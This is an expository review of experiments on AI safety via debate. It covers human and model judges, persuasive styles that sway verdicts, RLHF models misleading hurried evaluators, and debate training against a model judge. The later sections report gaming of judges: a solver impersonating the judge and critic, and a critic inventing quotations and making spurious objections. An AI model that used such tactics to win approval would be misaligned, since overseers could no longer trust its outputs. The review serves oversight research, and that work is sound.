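In a paper that the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026, Carro and colleagues sorted people by whether their beliefs were correct. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. One pair is about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned it, and the false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. People who believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft are more likely to accept the false statement.

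Each participant first chose between two general statements about the subject, which placed them in a correct-belief or a wrong-belief group of roughly equal size. They then chose between the two specific statements, either read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The team asked them not to look anything up. It analyzed responses from 507 people across five experiments.

The team capped turns at 100 words to keep people's attention. Debaters also had to argue consistently from the general belief behind their statement. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. These judges had no verified quotations, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

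Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. More people changed their minds among the 80 who questioned a consultant, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

### How good is 57.6%?

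After the debate, judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time. They got 53 of 92 answers right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 16-point improvement also started from below chance, because the false statements were plausible enough to mislead people at first.

Other data in the same paper give a better estimate. Participants in two experiments on panels also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Their accuracy rose less, from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105. Neither gain was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. This is strong evidence that the debates helped and that judges finished above chance, but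 the gain is about ten percentage points instead of 16.

The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. The final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could easily differ by chance (*p* is about 0.24). The change in accuracy was 19 points more favorable for debate, with *p* at about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests. But the consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve.

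The 57.6% average combines two belief groups with very different results. Judges with the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those with the wrong one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction. If debaters received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an honest debater would average +0.40 with the first group and −0.11 with the second. Debate moved the wrong-belief judges most, but training on their verdicts would still reward the liar. The individual judges in this group did not reach 50% accuracy in any of the human experiments, before or after discussion.

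The wrong-belief group might have improved partly because it started so low. Random answers the second time would tend to raise its accuracy from 20% toward 50%. But they would also have lowered the correct-belief group's accuracy, which went up.

The questions are another source of doubt, because the authors wrote all the statements and no experts in the subjects checked them. For example, the "true" statement about supersonic flight was that the United States banned it, although the honest debater described a ban only on flights over US territory. Loose wording might therefore explain some of the verdicts counted as errors. It could raise or lower the accuracy figures, but it wouldn't by itself explain why people switched to the right answer more often than away from it.

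Carro and colleagues acknowledge the lack of expert checking. They describe their questions as simple in structure and hard only because most people don't know the subjects. They say this limits how far the results apply to the complex tasks where oversight matters most. They also point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements. The study therefore measures how judges do on average, not how they would do against a debater that looks for the claims they are most likely to get wrong.

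### Confidence and related questions

Consultancy increased people's confidence more than debate did, even though it didn't improve their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with a consultant and from 58 to 68 with a debate.

Judges' confidence after a debate still helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. Among single judges and members of the human panels combined, 61% of verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 left only 28% of the verdicts, and 75% of them were correct. Developers could use this higher cutoff to cut the error rate from 39% to 25%, but they would need more than three judges for each verdict they kept. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

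In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether judges could apply what they learned from a debate to a related question. After the debate about the supersonic ban, they might ask judges whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed should find this easier to answer. The 89 judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the related one after the debate.

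The authors conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the original question again. But 58.4% is not significantly better than chance. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, ranging from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with full transfer and with almost none. Judges with the wrong general belief scored 47.9% on the second question, up from 31.3% on the first, while judges with the correct belief did slightly worse. Some of this may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two questions.

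### Panels

Carro and colleagues also tested majority voting by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. Group members never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterward. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant.

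Voting improves accuracy about as much as theory predicts. If people are each right 58.6% of the time, as in the combined sample, and make errors independently, a majority of three is right 62.8% of the time. But when most members of a group held the wrong general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% when most held the correct one. Developers can't select the better groups when a question is unsettled, because they wouldn't know which belief is correct.

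In one experiment, discussion made judges more confident but not more accurate. Groups of two to four people who had read a debate talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, while one of the authors encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, and their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed panels, one person joined two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each of which argued for one of the two statements. Participants didn't know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76. The models improved after reading the debate but lost most of that improvement in the discussion.

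### Language models judging the same debates

According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This claim is about improvement, because the stronger models were more accurate than the people throughout. Five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debates and 79% to 96% afterward. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, which left few errors to correct. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant.

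Three small open models were right between 68% and 74% of the time before debates, and all did worse afterward. Gemma-3-4B dropped the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

The team told models to adopt a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. After debates, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. People with wrong beliefs improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%. The team also tried to produce beliefs in the small models by altering their internal activations, but debate didn't significantly improve these models' accuracy under any method.

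The comparison with people is doubtful, because a model keeping to an assigned role differs from a person stubbornly holding a false belief. The instructions told the models to respond from the assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how the models handled these conflicting instructions.

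Panels of models did little better. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where on average half the judges were assigned a false belief, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring the judges to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a panel of seven judges that had a mix of models and different demographic personas. Either the models or the personas could be responsible for that gain.

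The abstract suggests that incorrect positions may be more persuasive than correct ones. In panels of three identical models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. That difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed in the mixed panels. The result also comes from discussions among judges, so it isn't direct evidence about whether liars win debates.

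### Which judges gained

The table compares the two experiments that sorted people by belief. The rows on science use the original experiment with 92 debate judges.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Science, correct general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
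| Science, wrong general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Three groups of judges were between 61% and 65% accurate before the debate and near 70% after it. The fourth group improved the most but still finished below chance. The measured benefit of debate can therefore be larger simply because the judges know less or the questions are more misleading. Final accuracy is a better guide than improvement to whether the judges' verdicts could be used to train a model.

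All four groups finished far below the 88% accuracy that judges reached in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. The verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment could also explain the difference, since neither experiment in the table gave judges evidence they could trust in the same way. No study has kept the evidence the same and changed only whether the judges started with an opinion.

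There is also little evidence about people who are sure of a wrong answer. In the science experiment, judges who held a wrong belief had an average confidence of only 61 out of 100 before the debate, partly because the experiment deliberately used unfamiliar topics. The COVID-19 study did include some judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident. They switched to the right answer in 33.3% of debates, compared with 61.5% for wrong judges whose confidence was below 40%. With a single consultant, the confident judges switched in 41.9% of sessions, so debate had no clear advantage for them. None of these studies varied the time limit, so it is unknown whether such judges would change their minds more often if they had more time.

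## How persuasive presentation changes human verdicts

Presentation can sway even a judge who starts with no opinion. A long answer can look thorough, and technical language can make a debater seem expert. Debate relies on the opponent to point out when a long answer adds little or a technical term means nothing. That objection affects the verdict only if the judge reads, understands and accepts it in the time available.

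Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that debate cannot rely on lies being easier to refute than to tell, because human judges are too easily influenced. Their experiment at Brown University tested whether changing one debater's style would change people's verdicts.

### Debates about detective stories

The team used four short mysteries with known culprits, including one about a stolen diamond necklace. For each story, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty.

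Each debate had six turns, in which the two sides described the case, made their arguments and then rebutted each other. They could choose which facts to emphasize but could not invent any. The judges never saw the original story, only the debate, which was about 610 to 830 words long.

The team first generated a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles, each aimed at a known bias in human judgment.

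| Bias | What the rewritten side did | Estimated shift toward that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used many more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Built its later arguments around the facts in its opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooking fallacies | Relied repeatedly on one fallacy, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

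The researchers applied each style to each side of every story, writing two versions each time. This gave 64 manipulated debates, and four plain ones brought the total to 68.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had worked on language models. Six models judged each debate, and a rewrite passed if at least one moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. If a rewrite failed, the team generated another. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of an average speech full of jargon. But a debater in training would also keep the styles that win, so the selection is fairly realistic.

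The bigger limitation is that the opponent never responded to the new style, because the team kept that side's turns unchanged from the plain debate. Nobody pointed out a false choice or asked what a piece of jargon meant, so the experiment doesn't test whether an opponent can expose the rhetoric. It shows only what rhetoric does when the other side argues its own case but ignores the rhetoric.

Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the culprit. The software showed one turn at a time and kept each on screen for at least as long as it would take to read at 600 words a minute, which came to 61 to 83 seconds per debate. The team then excluded 29 people who had read at 400 words a minute or faster and two who couldn't say what the story was about. The remaining 369 must have spent about a minute and a half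 or more on the debate, so skimming is unlikely to explain the results. But the judges had no deadline, so the experiment doesn't show whether hurried judges are easier to sway or whether more time would help.

### How far the verdicts moved

Judges chose the manipulated side in 58.6% of the manipulated debates. The team manipulated each side about equally often, so the figure would have been close to 50% if style had no effect. The 8.6-percentage-point difference is the study's main result (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

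To calculate it, Liu and colleagues used a signed logistic model, which predicts the chance that a judge picks side A, the side that always spoke first. Each debate gets a value *X*, which is +1 if side A was manipulated, −1 if side B was, and 0 if neither was. The model is

log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The number α captures any general preference for side A, and β captures the pull of the manipulation. With the fitted values of 0.448 and 0.366, the model predicts that 69.3% of judges choose A when A is manipulated, 61.0% when neither side is, and 52.0% when B is. Moving the manipulation from B to A therefore changes A's share by about 17 points, and half of that is 8.6.

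The model assumes that a manipulation helps both sides equally, but in the raw data it seemed to help only side B. Side A received 70.8% of verdicts when neither side was manipulated, 66.9% when A was, and 49.7% when B was. Only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation, so this imbalance could be due to chance. Still, the evidence that verdicts depend on which side uses a style is stronger than the evidence that using the style beats arguing plainly.

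None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 judges saw each style, and the estimates are too similar to rank. Two of the styles also changed the substance of the case. The wordy side had an extra reason, and the anchoring side tied its argument more closely to the facts, so a judge who gives weight to either isn't clearly making a mistake. The jargon and fallacy styles are cleaner tests of empty rhetoric, and they had the smallest estimated effects.

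Judges' average accuracy was the same, 51%, in the plain and the manipulated debates, because the team used the manipulations for and against the truth about equally often. But the published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the manipulation helped the side accusing the real culprit, and about 43% when it helped the other side.

An accuracy of 51% also means that these judges were close to guessing, and rhetoric does the most harm when judges are already weak. Suppose only the liar adopts one of these styles, and the log-odds shift by the model's estimate. An honest debater who would have won 60% of debates then wins 51%, and one who would have won 90% wins 86%. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first debater's average reward falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and the second's from 0.80 to 0.72.

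### Who spoke first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to an advantage for the first speaker, and say that balancing the order prevented confounding. But the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their reasoning, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Because the order never varied within a story, this gap could reflect either a first-speaker advantage or a difference in the stories' difficulty, and the data can't separate the two.

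Evidence from language models suggests an advantage for the second speaker instead. In the four plain debates, the six models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, whereas people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also reports that debates between models favored the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

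Organizers can control for the order of arguments without taking more of a judge's time. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round simultaneously, then produced a second copy of every debate with the order swapped. An order effect would still add errors to individual verdicts, but across many debates it wouldn't favor either side.

### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges in Liu and colleagues' study said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the style.

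Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the bias may have led judges to discount the argument. But having just rejected a side may also have made judges more willing to call it biased. Judges who identified the biased side were no better at finding the culprit than the others (52% against 51%).

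Experience and confidence were poor predictors of who would judge well. People familiar with a particular bias were no less likely to follow it. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, although high confidence did indicate accuracy in the experiments with hidden stories and in Carro and colleagues' study.

A judge can miss the decisive clue in a debate, as one did in the necklace story. The thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel wore a baggy suit. In a debate where the case against the colonel had been made wordy, the judge found that case more persuasive because of his "large pockets". Of the judges who explained their verdicts on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical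 evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical clues would therefore help only when the decisive clue is physical.

### The number of claims

Research on persuasion suggests that the amount of information matters more than style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Most were text chats about British policy questions, typically lasting 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight paid hours to prepare and could earn bonuses.

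The AI systems shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

The team then made the AI write at roughly human length and speed. The elite debaters had since received about eight hours of coaching, and the AI's lead over them disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

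People were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were false.

The experiment limited message length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of counterarguments. If so, a judge who reads a finished transcript at their own pace might be less vulnerable than someone in a live chat, though a deadline might remove that advantage.

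### What a word limit can do

The result gives organizers a reason to limit how much debaters write, but the limits remove only part of the AI's persuasive effect. In the coaching experiment, the AI shifted attitudes by about 13.8 points without limits and about 9.6 points with them, a reduction of roughly 30%. With the limits, the AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Milder limits on how an AI argues may have even less effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling it to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its messages without detectably reducing their effect, but telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did reduce the effect. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so a similar warning to judges may not help much.

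The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, and the restricted one about 350. Debate experiments already use tight limits. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 300 words, and the two sides in Liu and colleagues' debates shared 610 to 830. Style may therefore sway judges even at lengths where AI no longer out-persuades experts.

An equal length limit would at least have ruled out the verbosity manipulation, which works only if one side can write more than the other. But a strict limit can hurt the honest side, because a false claim made in ten words can take fifty to refute. Honest debaters had this problem in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

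Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues heard only one side of a policy question with no agreed right answer, and nobody paid them to be accurate. In a debate, an opponent who writes just as fast can challenge any of the 37 claims and has a reason to challenge the false ones. The findings therefore apply more to consultancy than to debate. They still matter for debate because judges who can't filter out false claims themselves depend on the opponent to do it.

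### Training on hurried judgments

Liu and colleagues told their models to use manipulative styles. Wen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a model could learn something similar from ordinary training. Its wrong answers became more convincing to evaluators who had three to ten minutes to check them.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, they were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations, more believable made-up evidence and subtler errors about cause and effect. The model's programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator thought to write. The evaluators weren't trying less hard with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and on average spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds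 instead of 540.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the training half of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They found that the code for the reading task had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also never gave the reward model the stories. The model being trained usually couldn't learn the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so the model being trained could score well only by sounding right.

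The critics repeated one of the two reading set-ups with complete stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

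Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that debate experiments hide the story from the judge. But the judges in those experiments had verified quotations and, in debates, a second debater arguing the other side.

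Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so they haven't overturned the finding that evaluators with a few minutes accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. But how often normal training would produce such a model is now in doubt. They accept that the risk is real and has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. Their corrected experiment also offers some hope for debate, because it suggests that a model may learn to be right if it can find the right answer and is rewarded for it.

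### Whether an equal opponent cancels the effect

When two copies of the same model debate, both can use the same tricks, so the advantages might cancel. In Liu and colleagues' formula, manipulating both sides equally has the same effect as manipulating neither. But the study included no debates between copies of the same model, so it did not test this assumption.

Economic theory and two experiments offer some support for debate as a way to inform judges. Boudreau and McCubbins cite a 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts that even an unsophisticated decision-maker will become fully informed if the interests of the competing sides are sufficiently opposed. Judges' accuracy also rose when Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, and when Carro and colleagues had one model argue both sides. But neither group trained its debaters over a long period to exploit human judges.

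Boudreau and McCubbins gave participants 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a math problem from the SAT, a college admissions test. Participants gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Two other participants, who had seen the correct answer, acted as competing experts. In the simplest version, each expert could only say "a" or "b".

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that competition made experts truthful enough to improve people's decisions. But *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that when competing experts only named an answer, people with lower math scores still did consistently worse than people with higher ones. The gap closed when the experts exchanged reasons, or when they faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would verify what they said. Small penalties could work as well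 as large ones.

This is encouraging for debate, since debaters exchange reasons and organizers can verify quotations. It also shows that a minute can be enough for a layperson to benefit from an argument between experts. But exchanging reasons didn't close the gap between easy and hard problems. People can also often check a reason about a short math problem for themselves, while a judge who can't check the reasons may have to judge them by how convincing they sound.

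Pitting debaters of equal skill against each other helps honesty most if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, which would favor honest debaters whose beliefs are true. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs tended to be rated higher in quality. The debates were also about subjective questions, so they can't show whether correct answers won more often.

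If both debaters write in jargon, they might have equal chances of winning, but the judge would spend more of the ten minutes working out what they mean. Removing persuasive tricks wouldn't be enough to make verdicts reliable, because Liu and colleagues' judges were right only 51% of the time when neither side used them. A debater might help the judge more by explaining an opponent's trick than by copying it, but none of these experiments measured how often such an explanation changes a person's verdict or how long it takes to follow.

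## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

The experiments with people test debate before any training, although debate is supposed to work through training. Researchers who study training use language models as judges, usually models weaker than the debaters. Their findings apply to human judges only to the extent that people and models judge alike.

### Why experimenters use models

Language models are cheaper and faster than human judges. Kenton and colleagues gave both reasons for using them in a 2024 study that covered nine sets of questions and took about five million calls to language models. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. At five minutes per decision, people would have needed more than 6,000 hours to make as many decisions as the models did.

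A model can also judge the same debate under several sets of rules with no memory of the earlier attempts. People learn as they go, which may explain some of debate's advantage in Rahman and colleagues' study.

In training experiments, researchers usually freeze the judge model, meaning they never update it. If its verdicts get worse, the cause must be a change in what the debaters write. Human judges' verdicts could also get worse because of boredom or staff turnover.

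### Three standards for transfer

How closely a model must resemble human judges depends on what a researcher wants to know. To predict how often a human judge would be right, the model has to be about as accurate as people. To help choose between debate and consultancy, it only has to be more accurate under whichever method makes people more accurate. A model that scores 80% under one method and 90% under the other could identify the better method for people who score 60% and 70%, respectively. To predict what debaters would learn from human verdicts, the model has to make the same mistakes as people, because training rewards debaters for any wrong answer the judge accepts.

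A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a person and a model judge the same 100 debates and each gets 70 right. If they err on the same 30 debates, they agree on all 100 verdicts. If they never err on the same debate, they agree on only 40. If their errors are independent, they would agree on about 58. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a trick that works on the model would also work on the person.

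### Four weak judges

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself judged. Some questions were about a text that the judge couldn't see. On others, in areas such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so it was at a disadvantage only if it knew less or reasoned less well than they did. A third group of questions included images.

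Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of question, but its advantage over the direct-answer baseline was less consistent. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though all four did better when they could read the text. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 improved with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without a debate.

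Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. A stand-in's results therefore depend on where its ability falls within a fairly narrow range, and it isn't clear where a person with ten minutes to judge a debate would fall in that range.

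Whether debate or consultancy led to more accurate verdicts also depended on who chose the answer. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of question. Judges believed a consultant about as readily when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. In debates, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. On questions about hidden texts, consultancy produced more accurate verdicts overall because the consultant was usually right.

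Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models' training had made them worse judges. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, and seldom on weighing two sides of an argument. Asking the judges to reason in writing before their verdict made them no more accurate, and sometimes less. If the team is right about the training, people would judge debates better than these mixed results suggest, because they have more practice at listening to disagreements. The team left a comparison with human judges to future work.

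### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which a weak judge benefits from debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem, and neither side has to defend a view it doesn't hold. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from colored grids.

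The study measured judges by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. One of those gains shrank to 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. Where the critic helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

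The successful pairings differed from the unsuccessful ones in two ways. The critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic said. When a critic took part, the judges in these pairings had done their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic seemed to discourage checking. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it.

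The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. A capable AI critic would easily meet the first condition against a layperson. The second is more doubtful, since automation bias might lead a hurried person to take the critic's word, much as gpt-oss-20B did. The human experiments on debate didn't measure checking this way, but researchers could by asking judges to show their work.

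Rebuttals rarely changed the model judges' verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. This matches the two-turn experiment with people, in which rebuttals didn't improve accuracy. If this result holds more widely, a human judge could read only one answer and one objection. But the study covers only single verdicts, and rebuttals might still matter when debaters learn from the outcome.

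### Training against a stand-in

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues put debaters through that kind of training. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. A solver wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The team compared three formats:

- **A:** the judge reads only the solution.
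- **AB:** a critic adds an objection.
- **ABA:** the solver also replies to the critic.

The researchers trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model for both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. In these three formats, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

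MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 60 of those 70 and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80% and a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.52. A judge that accepts all 100 is still right 70% of the time, but its MCC counts as 0. This makes MCC useful in training, where a solver may learn to get every solution accepted. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC.

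In format A, the MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held. A solver rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic raised the peak by only two points, and the team considers it more important that accuracy didn't fall afterward. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

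### Would people fall for the same tricks?

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. A person would probably notice them, so human judges may do better than this result suggests. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Those tactics seem more likely than impersonation to work on a layperson who can't do the mathematics.

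The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

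A word limit would also spare a human judge some reading, but it can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. People may similarly favor longer arguments, though Liu and colleagues' evidence on wordiness was inconclusive.

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which is the closest the study comes to simulating a hurried person. The weakened judge was most reliable in format ABA, less reliable in AB and least reliable in A. With the extra reply in ABA, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the standard judge in AB. A reply may therefore be worth reading when the judge has little capacity to check things alone, even though rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' study.

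The debates were poor. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The solver responded with capitals and accusations of its own. Despite this behavior, the solver's accuracy held up better in format ABA. The study doesn't show whether people would cope with the behavior equally well.

Another test used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the standard judge of the truth. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although in a separate test it had learned to recognize correct solutions accurately. The judge may have been hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been noisy. If people are more willing than the model judge to accept a good explanation, a truthful critic would persuade them more easily.

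According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, with less encouraging results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The starting model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could already solve most problems in the easier set. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens.

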